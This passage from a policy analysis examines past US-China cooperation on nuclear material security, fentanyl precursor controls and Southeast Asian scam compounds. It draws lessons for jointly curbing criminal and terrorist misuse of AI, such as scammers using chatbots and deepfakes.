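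The weapons laboratories have never resumed the programme. Washington's complaint that Chinese firms copy American AI models could similarly damage exchanges between AI laboratories, especially if an American politician blamed the exchanges for the copying.

### Cooperation after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave Washington a new reason to work with Chinese nuclear scientists, but the Chinese did not immediately share it. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China. He needed several visits and workshops to change their minds, and the approaching 2008 Beijing Olympics gave them a deadline.

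Before the Games, the two countries improved physical protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material totalling 7 million curies (a unit of radioactivity). They also removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. This work is evidence that a government can come to see a danger as its own, even if Beijing may not feel the same urgency about AI now. In this case, the change took years of technical discussion and an event that nobody wanted to see attacked.

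Los Alamos also proposed in 2004 to work with China on catching nuclear smugglers at borders. In January 2011 the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a centre where customs officers would learn to detect radiation, as Physics Today's *US—China nuclear cooperation* (2011) reported. At the same time, they signed an agreement on a larger centre for nuclear security.

The larger centre came out of the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings between 2010 and 2016 at which leaders made specific promises about securing nuclear material. President Hu Jintao promised at the first summit to build the centre, according to DefenceTalk. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) noted that both governments were then helping to pay for its construction. It opened on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last summit, and NTI's *Statement by Sam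 Nunn on the Opening of the Chinese Center* welcomed the opening.

The centre has a bunker for testing ways to stop nuclear thieves, including a blanket of razor wire that drops from the ceiling and machines that fill the room with fog. The United States provided much of the laboratory equipment, and the Energy Department obtained an exception to American law to send a little plutonium for calibrating the instruments. But the Rainforest Journalism Fund reported that, as of 2017, scientists from China's weapons academy had not taken part.

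### How a reactor in Nigeria gave up its uranium

China designed nine small research reactors, called miniature neutron source reactors. Four were in China and the others in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria, according to *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation* by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Each held about a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, which is weapons grade. To convert one, engineers replace its core with uranium enriched to below 20%, which nobody can use in a bomb without enriching it further, and send the old core back to China.

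China first converted a reactor in Beijing, in 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *All HEU removed from Nigeria* (2018). Ghana's reactor came next. Chinese scientists and colleagues from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois calculated how to get the same performance from the safer fuel, and China and the United States built a facility near Beijing to test each new core. Ghana's core cost $1.5 million, and Nuclear Engineering International, citing Xinhua, put the whole project at more than $20 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that led the American side, announced in July 2017 that the team had finished the conversion on 13 July (NNSA 2017). On 29 August, it reported that the team had returned about a kilogram of uranium to China the day before.

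The Nigerian reactor was at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria, where a Nigerian research centre operated it and held the fuel. Nigeria's atomic energy commission asked for the conversion in 2016. Omeje's *Nigerian Nuclear Regulatory Authority Experience on NIRR-1 Core Conversion* describes how Chinese engineers then made and tested a new core, and how the Nigerian regulator carried out its own reviews and inspections before authorising the work.

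The removal nearly fell through. On 20 October 2018 American, British, Norwegian and Chinese experts were waiting in Ghana when violence near the reactor led the regional governor to impose a curfew. American diplomats needed two days to get an exemption, and the team then had only 24 hours for work that usually took days. Military Times' *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material* (2019) gives the details:

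- **Moving in.** A Russian cargo plane landed at 1.30 a.m. on 23 October with the team and a 30-ton container that could survive a plane crash. The Nigerian army and American guards protected the site.
- **Taking out the core.** Technicians built a platform over the reactor's six-metre pool, lowered a grapple, and lifted the core into a shielded cask. They sealed the cask inside two larger ones.
- **Shipping it.** Soldiers guarded the uranium for about five weeks while officials obtained permission to fly it over other countries. The plane left on 4 December and reached Shijiazhuang, in northern China, two days later.
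- **Paying.** The removal cost about $5.5 million. The United States paid $4.3 million, Britain $900,000 and Norway $290,000. China paid nothing towards it but took the uranium.

IAEA inspectors and experts from the United States, China, Russia and the Czech Republic watched the old fuel being loaded for removal, according to NNSA (2018). The IAEA's *Nigeria Converts its Research Reactor from HEU to LEU Fuel* (2018) reports that the new core reached full power after a month of tests. Outside observers could therefore confirm that the dangerous fuel had gone and that the reactor still worked.

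American officials did not track the uranium after it reached China. *Shipment of Irradiated HEU Nuclear Fuel from Nigeria to China* (Dewes, Bolshinsky and colleagues, 2019) reports that it went into interim storage. An NNSA official admitted that Washington did not know what China would eventually do with it, and a former White House adviser thought it might end up in China's stockpile. Washington accepted that risk because China already had nuclear weapons and the purpose was to keep the material from groups such as Boko Haram.

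The team flew to Nigeria at a very bad time politically. Hours earlier, Trump had threatened to enlarge the American nuclear arsenal and named China as one of the countries he had in mind.

### Why it worked, and why there was less of it later

Uranium suits this kind of cooperation. It is scarce and can be weighed, and only one institution in Nigeria had any. Nigeria wanted to get rid of it and got an equally useful reactor in exchange, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to give anything up. China was also taking back uranium it had supplied, which is customary in the nuclear trade.

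The work exposed few secrets because the reactors were small and civilian. The two countries made no progress on cooperation between their weapons laboratories during those years, which suggests that what they worked on mattered at least as much as their overall relations.

The results were modest, though. Ghana and Nigeria together gave up about two kilograms, or 0.03% of the more than 6,725 kilograms of uranium and plutonium that NNSA said it had removed or accounted for worldwide by the end of 2018. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and the nine Chinese reactors together held less than half of that. Terrorists could still have combined a stolen core with uranium from elsewhere, or used it to spread radiation. The two removals also took twelve years, counting from the start of preparations in 2006.

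The decline had several causes. The summits ended in 2016, so leaders no longer had a regular occasion that required them to announce something. Washington and Beijing had held their first talks devoted to nuclear security only that February, as China-US Focus noted. The remaining reactors abroad were also in countries where conversion was harder to arrange. When *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel* appeared, those in Pakistan, Iran and Syria still ran on weapons-grade uranium.

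Relations were deteriorating too. In 2018 Washington sharply restricted civilian nuclear exports to China after a review led by the National Security Council, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China*. Washington feared theft and military use of the technology, and Pan writes that it had some grounds, since American prosecutors had accused Chinese hackers of breaking into the reactor maker Westinghouse. In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019), Ford, an assistant secretary of state, used civilian nuclear cooperation as his case study of how to compete with Beijing.

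Congress later closed the American weapons laboratories to most citizens of four countries, including China. The law exempts people involved in certain nonproliferation or counterterrorism efforts, according to AIP, a physics institute, which leaves room for this kind of work. The legal limits make joint work slower and politically riskier, but they do not rule it out. A defence bill of December 2025 added specialists to protect Energy Department staff from spies during laboratory exchanges abroad, The Washington Times (2025) reported. At the time, a House committee was claiming that the department's work with China had helped Chinese weapons programmes, repeating the accusation of 1999.

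By July 2026, according to NTI (2026), strategic competition had "derailed official engagement on nuclear security". American and Chinese experts met unofficially at the Beijing centre that month and discussed, among other topics, using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites.

### Zheng's three pillars

Replying to Chan, Zheng Lefeng credits three things with keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists: strict control of the critical materials and technologies, duties on governments to regulate everyone within their borders, and a consensus among major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng doubts that these can simply be applied to something as cheap and widespread as AI.

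The consensus against nuclear terrorism is the easiest part of nuclear security cooperation to extend to AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative already condemns terrorists' misuse of AI, and no American official would defend it. But the nuclear consensus had an unusually clear target, since no private person has a legitimate use for an atomic bomb. Many people use hacking tools legitimately, so a consensus on AI would be firm on pathogens but rather vague on hacking.

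The duties that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 places on governments could also be a model for AI. The Council adopted the resolution in April 2004 with the votes of both the United States and China. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to secure the related materials at home and to control their export. Each government carries out these duties itself, so Washington and Beijing can both comply without exchanging secrets or agreeing on a list of terrorists.

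The resolution's "related materials" include technology that treaties cover or that governments have put on their control lists. A government could arguably extend the resolution to an AI model for designing pathogens by listing the model, although the drafters did not have such models in mind. The resolution would still not cover hacking tools or chatbots that help with ordinary bombs. Enforcement is also weak, because the committee that oversees the resolution relies largely on governments' own reports and has no inspectors.

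### Is there an AI equivalent of uranium?

Control of materials is the most difficult pillar to transfer to AI, because someone first has to decide what counts as the material. The three obvious candidates are leading chips, model weights (the trained parameters), and access to models that companies run on their own computers.

| | Can its owner tell that some is missing? | Does a terrorist need it? | Can anyone take it back? |
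|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium | Yes, by measuring it | Yes, for a uranium bomb | Yes |
| Leading chips | Yes, by counting them | Only to train or run a large model himself | Yes, if someone finds them |
| Weights of a closed model | Not from a count, because a copy leaves the original in place | Only to run that model himself | No |
| Access to a hosted model | Company records show who used it | Yes, if he has no model of his own | Yes, by closing the account |

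The comparison with nuclear material is strongest for chips. Few companies can make them, they are physical objects with serial numbers, and training a frontier model takes so many that no terrorist group is likely to manage it. In this respect, a large data centre is like a uranium enrichment plant. Governments that tracked large chip purchases would probably notice a criminal group trying to build a data centre that size.

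But terrorists don't need to train a model, just as they wouldn't need an enrichment plant if they could steal enriched uranium. The members of Boko Haram who asked chatbots about bombs needed only a subscription. Beijing is also unlikely to treat chip controls aimed at China as a shared defence.

Model weights are more like the stolen uranium, because whoever has them can use the model without its developer's permission. A developer can borrow two parts of the system that the scientists demonstrated in 1998, physical protection and control over who handles the material, though these help only if it hasn't released the weights. The accounting doesn't carry over, because it detects theft by finding that material is missing, and copying weights leaves the original intact. Stolen copies also can't be flown home as uranium can.

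O'Hanlon argues that computers are harder to monitor than nuclear sites. His argument applies less to the huge data centres where companies train frontier models than to a laptop that runs a small model.

Hosted access is the least like a material but possibly the easiest to control. The company keeps the model and sells answers, so it can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Converting Ghana's reactor to low-enriched uranium was similar in that physicists could continue their research without weapons-grade uranium on site, much as a biologist can use a chatbot that won't help with pathogens. Low-enriched uranium is a stronger barrier, however, because a persistent user may talk a chatbot out of a refusal. Custom-made DNA may be a better comparison to uranium because it is a physical product that companies manufacture and ship.

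On the evidence, Zheng is right that material controls will not work for AI as they did for uranium, except perhaps to stop terrorists from training their own frontier models. The Nigerian project may be more useful as an example of how two rivals can help another country. Shared minimum safeguards do little to stop a user who can find a model in a third country, but Washington and Beijing could offer developers there the same tests and safeguards, as they offered Nigeria a new reactor core. Nigeria accepted because its reactor would work as well as before, and those developers would want the same assurance about their models.

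## Controlling fentanyl ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid involved in most American overdose deaths, and Chinese companies supply many of its ingredients. These chemicals also go into medicines, pesticides and plastics, whereas almost nobody has a lawful use for weapons-grade uranium. For years, police in both countries have had to keep criminals from getting something that many other people need, a problem that resembles AI misuse more closely than nuclear theft does. The two governments often quarrelled in those years, so the record shows whether joint work against criminals survives a dispute about something else.

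### From the finished drug to its ingredients

China and the United States set up a formal exchange of drug intelligence in 2002. In 2017 alone, Chinese officials passed on more than 400 leads about fentanyl purchases, according to *Partners needed in war against drugs* (Zhang, 2026). At the time, American officials worried mainly about finished fentanyl shipped directly from China. Chemists could get around the law by making a slightly different drug with similar effects, which was easy to do, and the new version stayed legal until officials listed it as a controlled drug.

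China closed this gap on 1 May 2019 by controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. The class is defined by chemical structure, so it automatically covers new variants. Zhang, citing a 2025 US government report, writes that no such drugs coming directly from China have been seized since the 2019 change.

But the trade continued in a different form. Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, told a House subcommittee that Chinese firms and brokers now mostly supply precursor ingredients to Mexican criminal groups, which make the drug themselves. She also cited the State Department's statement that it had no evidence of the Chinese government deliberately directing drug shipments to the United States. In her view, the problem is a minority of companies hidden in a very large, mostly legal industry.

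### How a list works, and how sellers get round it

To control an ingredient, Chinese officials publish its name and the date the rules take effect. Exporters then need a licence to ship it, customs officers check cargoes, and the police investigate anyone who sells it illegally. For some chemicals, China requires this licence only for exports to the United States, Canada and Mexico, which may tempt dealers to send them through another country.

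Dealers can also sell drugs that the 2019 definition of fentanyl-type drugs does not cover, such as nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. American cases against Chinese companies in 2024 included allegations about a nitazene. China now controls the whole nitazene family, along with fentanyl-type drugs and synthetic cannabinoids. ECNS's *China, U.S. keeping drug control on a steady track* (2026) reports that China lists 412 drugs individually.

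Officials can't easily do the same for ingredients. Once China lists a chemical, sellers often switch to an alternative that may still be legal, according to Inkstick. War on the Rocks points out that drug makers can also use industrial and household chemicals too common for any government to reasonably restrict.

Police can sometimes act even when a chemical is not on the list. In May 2026 American investigators gave China information about two suspects, and in August Chinese police arrested 21 people and seized unlisted ingredients for synthetic cannabinoids. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that two Americans had allegedly bought such chemicals to make drugs for prison inmates. Information like this about particular people and what they are doing can be more useful than a longer list.

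### Taiwan and the suspension of 2022

On 5 August 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight measures in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The seventh suspended cooperation on drugs. Others ended cooperation against transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases, and several sets of military talks. According to China Daily (2022), a White House official called the suspension of drug cooperation "unacceptable" and said that the overdose epidemic had killed more than 100,000 Americans in the previous year.

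Beijing had little cooperation left to suspend. Brookings found that the two countries had not cooperated on drug law enforcement for more than two years before they resumed in 2023. Zhang blames Washington, which had imposed sanctions on China's national narcotics laboratory over human rights in Xinjiang. Both governments had thus put other disputes ahead of their work on drugs, though only Beijing had formally suspended drug cooperation in retaliation.

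Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. A new working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. Beijing says the two sides have exchanged information more than a hundred times since the start of that year, though Liu notes that American accounts are too sparse to confirm what the exchanges achieved.

She does give one example of a concrete result. In November 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against a chemical company, Hubei Aoks, and several of its employees, and said Chinese police had told them of arrests and of the company's dissolution. The prosecutors rely on Beijing to arrest people they charge in China.

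### The tariffs and the Busan bargain

After returning to office in 2025, Trump imposed duties of 20% on Chinese goods, citing Beijing's failure to stop sellers of fentanyl ingredients. He halved the duties after meeting Xi in Busan that October, in exchange for a promise to crack down, according to Japan Today's *China makes arrests on fentanyl networks but U.S. wants convictions*. Chinese officials have called Washington's use of the fentanyl issue blackmail.

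The remaining 10% duty ended after the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the emergency law behind the duties did not allow a president to impose tariffs (Mondaq, *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy*, 2026).

Beijing carried on anyway, and in March state media announced seven arrests in Hubei province, the first China had publicised in years. An American official replied, "We want to see seizures and convictions, not just arrests." In August a court in Wuhan sentenced a man to six years in prison and his son to five and a half for organising illegal sales of 123 batches of controlled stimulants. The case began with a 2023 tip from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

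China also kept adding to its lists, often around the time of a summit.

| When | China's step | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Suspends cooperation on drugs | Pelosi has just visited Taiwan |
| November 2023 | Agrees to resume, and warns chemical sellers | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside |
| September 2024 | Controls seven more ingredients | Working group active |
| July 2025 | Controls two more | American fentanyl duties at 20% |
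| November 2025 | Requires licences to send 13 chemicals to North America | Trump has halved the duties after Busan |
| May 2026 | Adds three to the North American list | A week after the Beijing summit |
| September 2026 | North American list reaches 18 | Days before the Washington summit |

The last figure comes from Associated Press' *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026). Governments like to have something to announce at a summit, so the timing doesn't prove that Beijing was holding these measures back. Beijing also took some steps in 2024 and 2025 without a summit. Still, the pattern fits the Brookings finding that China expects "tangible paybacks" for its help.

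Cooperation continued after the end of the tariff that was said to have forced it, but pressure may still have helped. Washington had told Beijing that it expected to bring back equivalent duties under another law, and the two countries had a wider trade truce to protect. But the replacement duties have a different purpose. Washington has charged 12.5% on Chinese goods since July, citing forced labour. On 25 November it proposed a further 20% duty on China over excess factory capacity, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). Arresting chemical dealers would not address either complaint, so Beijing now has less to gain from such arrests than it had at Busan.

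### Did it save lives?

American overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at 107,941 in 2022. They fell to 105,007 in 2023, 79,384 in 2024 and, according to provisional figures, about 70,000 in 2025. Most of the fall in 2024 was in deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs, which dropped by about a third, from 72,776 to 47,735.

*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a major disruption of the trade caused deaths to fall sharply and was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". It draws on US and Canadian government data and on Reddit posts, where mentions of fentanyl shortages rose sharply in mid-2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that deaths began falling in Canada around the same time, although Canada has relied more on public health measures such as supervised places to take drugs. Canadian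 criminals also get ingredients from China, so a shortage there would explain why deaths fell in both countries.

U.S. overdose deaths began falling in mid-2023, when Beijing was still refusing to cooperate, and more than a year before the controls of September 2024. That timing makes it hard to accept the conclusion of Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026), which took the study as a sign that diplomatic pressure had done more than decades of street arrests. If Chinese action started the decline, Beijing must have acted outside the working group, perhaps on its own initiative or to improve the mood before Woodside. The group's work could at most have helped keep deaths falling.

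Liu mentions several other explanations, including wider access to naloxone (a medicine that reverses overdoses), better treatment, more careful drug users and changes within the Mexican cartels. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* gives another, that many of the people at highest risk had already died. That could have happened in Canada too, so the similar timing there does not rule it out. Liu concludes that Chinese controls may have contributed but that nobody has proved it, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

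Trump has claimed a much clearer success. Global Times reported that at his press conference on 20 November, he repeatedly said fentanyl entering the United States by sea had fallen by 97%. Even if the figure is right, it covers only one route, and Mexican groups produce much of the drug just across a land border.

### Lessons for criminal use of AI

No one appears to have proposed the fentanyl arrangement as a model for AI. Cui Fan, the economist who commented on Trump's "joint guardrails", comes closest. He told Global Times that fentanyl showed how practical cooperation could help with global problems when the two countries shared interests, but he did not suggest copying the fentanyl working group or lists. In Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation on drugs had brought results and could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", then turned to the risks of AI, according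 to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Force Distance Times (2024) has argued against any cooperation with Beijing on AI, on the grounds that precedent shows it would use a partnership for its own ends. The 2022 suspension gives that argument some support, because Beijing withdrew from both work against drug gangs and talks meant to prevent accidents between the two militaries at sea. It could drop an AI incident channel just as easily during a crisis over Taiwan, when a gang's attack disguised as China's would be most dangerous.

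Beijing may have more to lose from suspending cooperation on AI, however. American deaths led Washington to negotiate over fentanyl, while a senior Chinese narcotics official describes China's drug situation as generally stable. Criminals could use either country's AI models against people in the other, so each country is both a supplier and a possible victim. This shared risk gives Beijing a reason to keep cooperating only if it believes the danger to China is real.

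Washington would still depend on Beijing to enforce any agreement inside China. American officials can't close an account at a Chinese AI company, just as they couldn't arrest the staff of Hubei Aoks. Enforcement may also be hard for Beijing, because Chinese law, according to War on the Rocks, lacks the conspiracy and racketeering offences that help prosecutors pursue whole networks. Liu wants Congress to judge cooperation on fentanyl by results such as refused licences, prosecutions and closed companies, because a longer list of controlled ingredients proves very little. For AI, the equivalent measures might be how many malicious users companies have banned and how their models perform in independent tests.

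Lists would have the same problem with AI. A filter that blocks particular dangerous questions is like a list of chemicals, and a user can reword a question in seconds. A rule against any substantial help with growing a dangerous virus is more like the class control of 2019. Like Chan's common safeguards, such a rule would be much harder to apply to hacking than to pathogens. Unlike drug regulators, AI companies can change a filter without waiting for several ministries to agree.

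Supporters can reply that partial success is still worth having. Brookings argues that fentanyl is so deadly that even limited control of the supply can save lives. Fulcrum goes further and says the two countries have shown that practical cooperation on drugs can work without progress on high politics. Its evidence includes the American extradition of a drug fugitive to China in April 2026, the first in recent years. Washington had been wary of Chinese extradition requests since a Chinese witness in a 1988 heroin case won asylum in the United States.

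But 2026 had frequent summits, so it is a poor test of whether police work can continue without them. The Wuhan case is a slightly better test. The American tip came in 2023, when Beijing refused to cooperate for most of the year, and it led to two convictions three years later.

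## Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

Online scammers steal from people in both the United States and China, whereas fentanyl has given Washington more reason to worry than Beijing. Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, guarded sites in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos where workers, many of them captives, deceive strangers over the internet. Chinese gangs run most of the compounds and already use AI, so both governments have a reason to act against this kind of misuse now. However, their best-known joint raid on scammers took place in Dubai, not Southeast Asia.

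### Inside a compound

The compounds grew out of casinos. Chinese gangs moved illegal gambling to Southeast Asia after Xi Jinping began an anti-corruption campaign in 2012, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025). (The Commission advises Congress and is critical of Beijing.) When the pandemic kept Chinese gamblers and workers at home, the gangs converted empty casinos and hotels into scam centers and began trafficking workers from other countries.

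A typical recruit answers an advertisement for an online marketing job and ends up in a walled compound with armed guards. He works long hours, and the guards beat him if he misses his quota or tries to escape. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that gangs were holding 220,000 forced labourers in Cambodia and Myanmar alone. American prosecutors allege that a manager at Shunda, a compound in Myanmar, took part in punishing trafficked workers, according to The Hacker News' *Global Crackdown Arrests 276, Shuts 9 Crypto Scam Centers, Seizes $701M* (2026).

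Much of the compounds' work is a fraud called pig butchering, in which the scammer builds up a victim's trust before taking their money, as a farmer fattens a pig before slaughter. The scammer poses as an attractive stranger on a dating app, moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging service and keeps it going for weeks or months. He then claims to have made money in cryptocurrency. The victim puts a little money into a convincing but fake trading platform, which may let her withdraw some "earnings" to reassure her. Then she puts in her savings and loses them.

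The gang pays launderers to pass the money through many digital wallets until its origin is hard to trace. The gang can find launderers through advertisements on messaging apps. In September 2026 American officials acted against Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run marketplace for scammers, and restrained $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency in one day, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

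Local armed groups and officials often profit too. One militia in Myanmar was receiving about $192 million a year from the compounds at Shwe Kokko and passing half to the military government, according to a 2024 study that the Commission cites. When Thailand tried to cut off internet access across the border, some compounds installed satellite connections.

### What AI adds

AI has made it much easier to scam people in a foreign language. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), a later report by the Commission, describes a Kenyan man whom traffickers took to KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. He used ChatGPT to pose as a Texas cattle rancher and an Alabama soybean producer, and it gave him local expressions and believable answers to detailed questions. Scammers also use chatbots to write opening messages and hold more conversations at once, and image generators to make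 profile pictures that a reverse image search won't find.

Other software changes a scammer's face during a video call or imitates the voice of someone the victim knows. In July 2025 a Florida woman got a call from someone she was certain was her daughter, crying and asking for $15,000 for bail. The Commission does not connect that call to a particular compound. It is hard to tell how many compounds use such tools, though one supplier claimed in its own advertisement to have installed face-swapping software at more than 1,000 of them.

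Nobody appears to have measured AI's share of the losses. Measuring it would be difficult because victims rarely know whether a person or a program wrote a message, and a scammer without a chatbot might have managed with ordinary translation software. Gangs still traffic workers, which is some evidence that AI has not yet replaced them. The Commission concludes that gangs have so far used AI mainly to make human scammers more effective, but also to find vulnerable people online and write fake job advertisements aimed at them.

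In *US worried by rise in 'foreigner butchering' scams being run from China*, the Commission's vice chair, Michael Kuiken, tells Mathieson he thinks AI will eventually make large compounds unnecessary. A few people in an apartment could then do the work of a compound. If the apartment were in China, American police could do very little without Beijing's help.

Chan's list of forbidden answers would not help much against these scams, because explaining soybean prices or translating a compliment is harmless in itself. An AI company is more likely to catch scammers by looking at what an account does over time. OpenAI has disrupted several scam operations that used ChatGPT, including a Chinese-language group in Cambodia that was producing romance, job and investment scams in several languages. Chan wants American and Chinese companies to exchange information about how such groups operate.

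### Counting the losses

Published estimates of the damage measure different things. The broadest comes from experts convened by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), and the latest American estimate is an FBI figure reported in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Pig-Butchering Crackdown*.

| Estimate | Whose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $63.9 billion in revenue, 2023 | USIP's experts | Pig butchering worldwide, $43.8 billion of it from compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar |
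| At least $5 billion in American losses, 2024 | The Commission, citing expert testimony | A deliberately conservative estimate for pig butchering |
| At least $10 billion in American losses, 2024 | US Treasury | Scams based in Southeast Asia; the Commission does not explain the method |
| $11.4 billion in American losses, 2025 | FBI | Fraud involving cryptocurrency, wherever the criminals are |
| More than $500 million in Chinese losses, January–August 2019 | Chinese reports | Pig butchering only |
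| A 30% fall in Chinese losses, 2024 | Chinese government | Online scams; a change, without a total |

The Commission used the $5 billion figure in July 2025 and the $10 billion figure in March 2026. Both are estimates for 2024, so the difference does not mean that losses doubled. The FBI's figure includes criminals with no connection to Southeast Asia but leaves out victims who paid in other ways.

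Recent Chinese figures mostly count police work. Chinese police solved 258,000 telecom fraud cases in 2025 and intercepted 3.6 billion fraudulent calls (Zhang Jiahao, 2026, *China, U.S., UAE police jointly arrest 276 suspects in Dubai fraud crackdown*). These numbers show that Beijing takes fraud seriously, but without a recent total for Chinese losses, it is unclear whether the compounds hurt China or the United States more.

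### The Prince Group

In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born founder of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running an online fraud and money-laundering empire. They allege that his company, which also had property and banking businesses, operated at least ten forced-labour compounds. Chen and the company deny wrongdoing. The prosecutors also announced that the United States had taken control of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, and was asking a court to confiscate it.

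They did not explain how it had got the coins. Nearly five years earlier, on 29 December 2020, hackers had taken 127,272 bitcoin from Chen's mining business in about two hours, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*. Chen and his company sent some 1,500 public messages offering a reward for the coins' return, but did not get them back.

In November 2025 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the United States of the hack. Its investigators thought it odd that the thief had barely touched the bitcoin for nearly four years before moving it in mid-2024. According to MEXC's *AS Mencuri Bitcoin Senilai $15 Miliar dari Raja Penipuan Tiongkok?*, Arkham, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, had labelled the receiving wallets as belonging to the US government.

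The two amounts are so close that the coins Washington holds are very probably the stolen ones, but that doesn't show who stole them. American investigators might have got the keys from someone close to Chen, or a friendly hacker might have taken the coins and handed them over. Washington could weaken the Chinese accusation by explaining how it got the coins, but the prosecutors have declined to comment.

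After a months-long joint investigation with China, Cambodia arrested Chen on 6 January 2026 and sent him to Beijing. It had revoked his Cambodian citizenship the month before. Chinese police stressed that Chen was a Chinese citizen and that the case was theirs to handle, according to VietTimes' *Chen Zhi bị đưa về Trung Quốc*. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, so an American court is unlikely to try him soon.

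China therefore has custody of Chen, while the United States holds the bitcoin. The U.S. claim to it is still in dispute in a federal court in Brooklyn, where dozens of other parties, including Chen, have also filed claims. His lawyers want the judge to make the U.S. government explain how it got the bitcoin, while prosecutors argue that he has no standing to bring a claim. When Chen arrived in Beijing, Washington had not announced any plan to compensate victims.

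Beijing might also make a claim. In October 2026 a court in Tianjin accepted a request to confiscate nearly 62,000 bitcoin and other assets in the case of Qian Zhimin, who is in prison in Britain, according to Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case*. Chinese prosecutors are evidently willing to pursue bitcoin while another country holds the suspect.

The evidence is also split between the two countries. Chinese police can question Chen, and American investigators have the evidence that led them to his business and bitcoin. There is no public sign that the two sides have shared any of it.

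Washington has reason to be careful about sharing information with Beijing, because the Commission reads the American indictment as alleging that Prince Group bribed officials in China's police and intelligence ministries. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* quotes less specific lines from a related court filing. In them, prosecutors allege that Chen's group used political influence to protect itself from those ministries and bribed "public officials" for warnings of raids, but they don't give the officials' nationality. Even this weaker allegation would make an American investigator hesitate to tell Chinese police about the next target.

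### Two campaigns

Beijing fights the compounds mainly by arresting people and putting pressure on its neighbours. Chinese authorities prosecuted about 78,000 people for online fraud in 2024, 54% more than the year before, and brought back more than 8,000 Chinese citizens from Southeast Asian compounds in 2025. Chinese courts have imposed life sentences in similar cases, and death sentences in some that involved violence or forced labour, according to legal experts cited in MEXC's *Pengusaha China terkait penyitaan Bitcoin senilai $15 miliar dideportasi dari Kamboja*.

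Pressure from China on its neighbours can work quickly. In January 2025 traffickers abducted a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, in Thailand and took him to a compound in Myanmar. Chinese tourist arrivals in Thailand reportedly fell by a third. Thailand's prime minister promised Xi Jinping closer police cooperation in early February, and by the end of the month her government had let Chinese security forces take part in raids across the Myanmar border.

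American officials have mainly targeted money and technology. They imposed sanctions on compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia in September 2025, and in October they joined Britain in sanctioning 146 people and entities linked to Prince Group. In November the Justice Department announced a Scam Center Strike Force. In one set of actions, the Strike Force restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites, according to the department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. The FBI also looks for people who are still being cheated and warns them. By April 2026 it had reached almost 9,000 people and estimated that this had saved them $562 million.

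Each government has strengths the other lacks. Beijing can get a suspect out of Cambodia, which Washington did not manage with Chen, while Washington can freeze cryptocurrency and get help from American technology companies. Together they might have captured a gang's leaders and seized its money and computers at the same time. As things are, the gangs can often rebuild. According to The Week's *From a fake job offer to a fortified scam compound* (2026), American congressional investigators stress that Chen's removal did not dismantle the wider network.

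### Did Chinese pressure push the gangs towards Americans?

The Commission says that Beijing has mainly cracked down on compounds with Chinese victims, which has encouraged the gangs to defraud Americans instead. It notes that in 2024 Chinese losses fell by 30% while American losses rose by about 40%. After China-led raids, gangs at Shwe Kokko also began advertising for English speakers who could cheat Americans and Europeans, and compounds in Laos lured Indians with false job offers for the same purpose.

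In 2021 China's highest court issued an opinion on fraud committed from abroad against victims inside China. The Commission thinks the gangs took this to mean that foreign victims didn't count, and some adopted the motto "Chinese don't scam Chinese". The court made clear in 2024 that defrauding people outside China is also a crime. But foreign victims almost never report to Chinese police, so prosecutors have little evidence. Some former compound workers now run small scams from inside China that target only foreigners, and the Commission found at least 40 such court cases.

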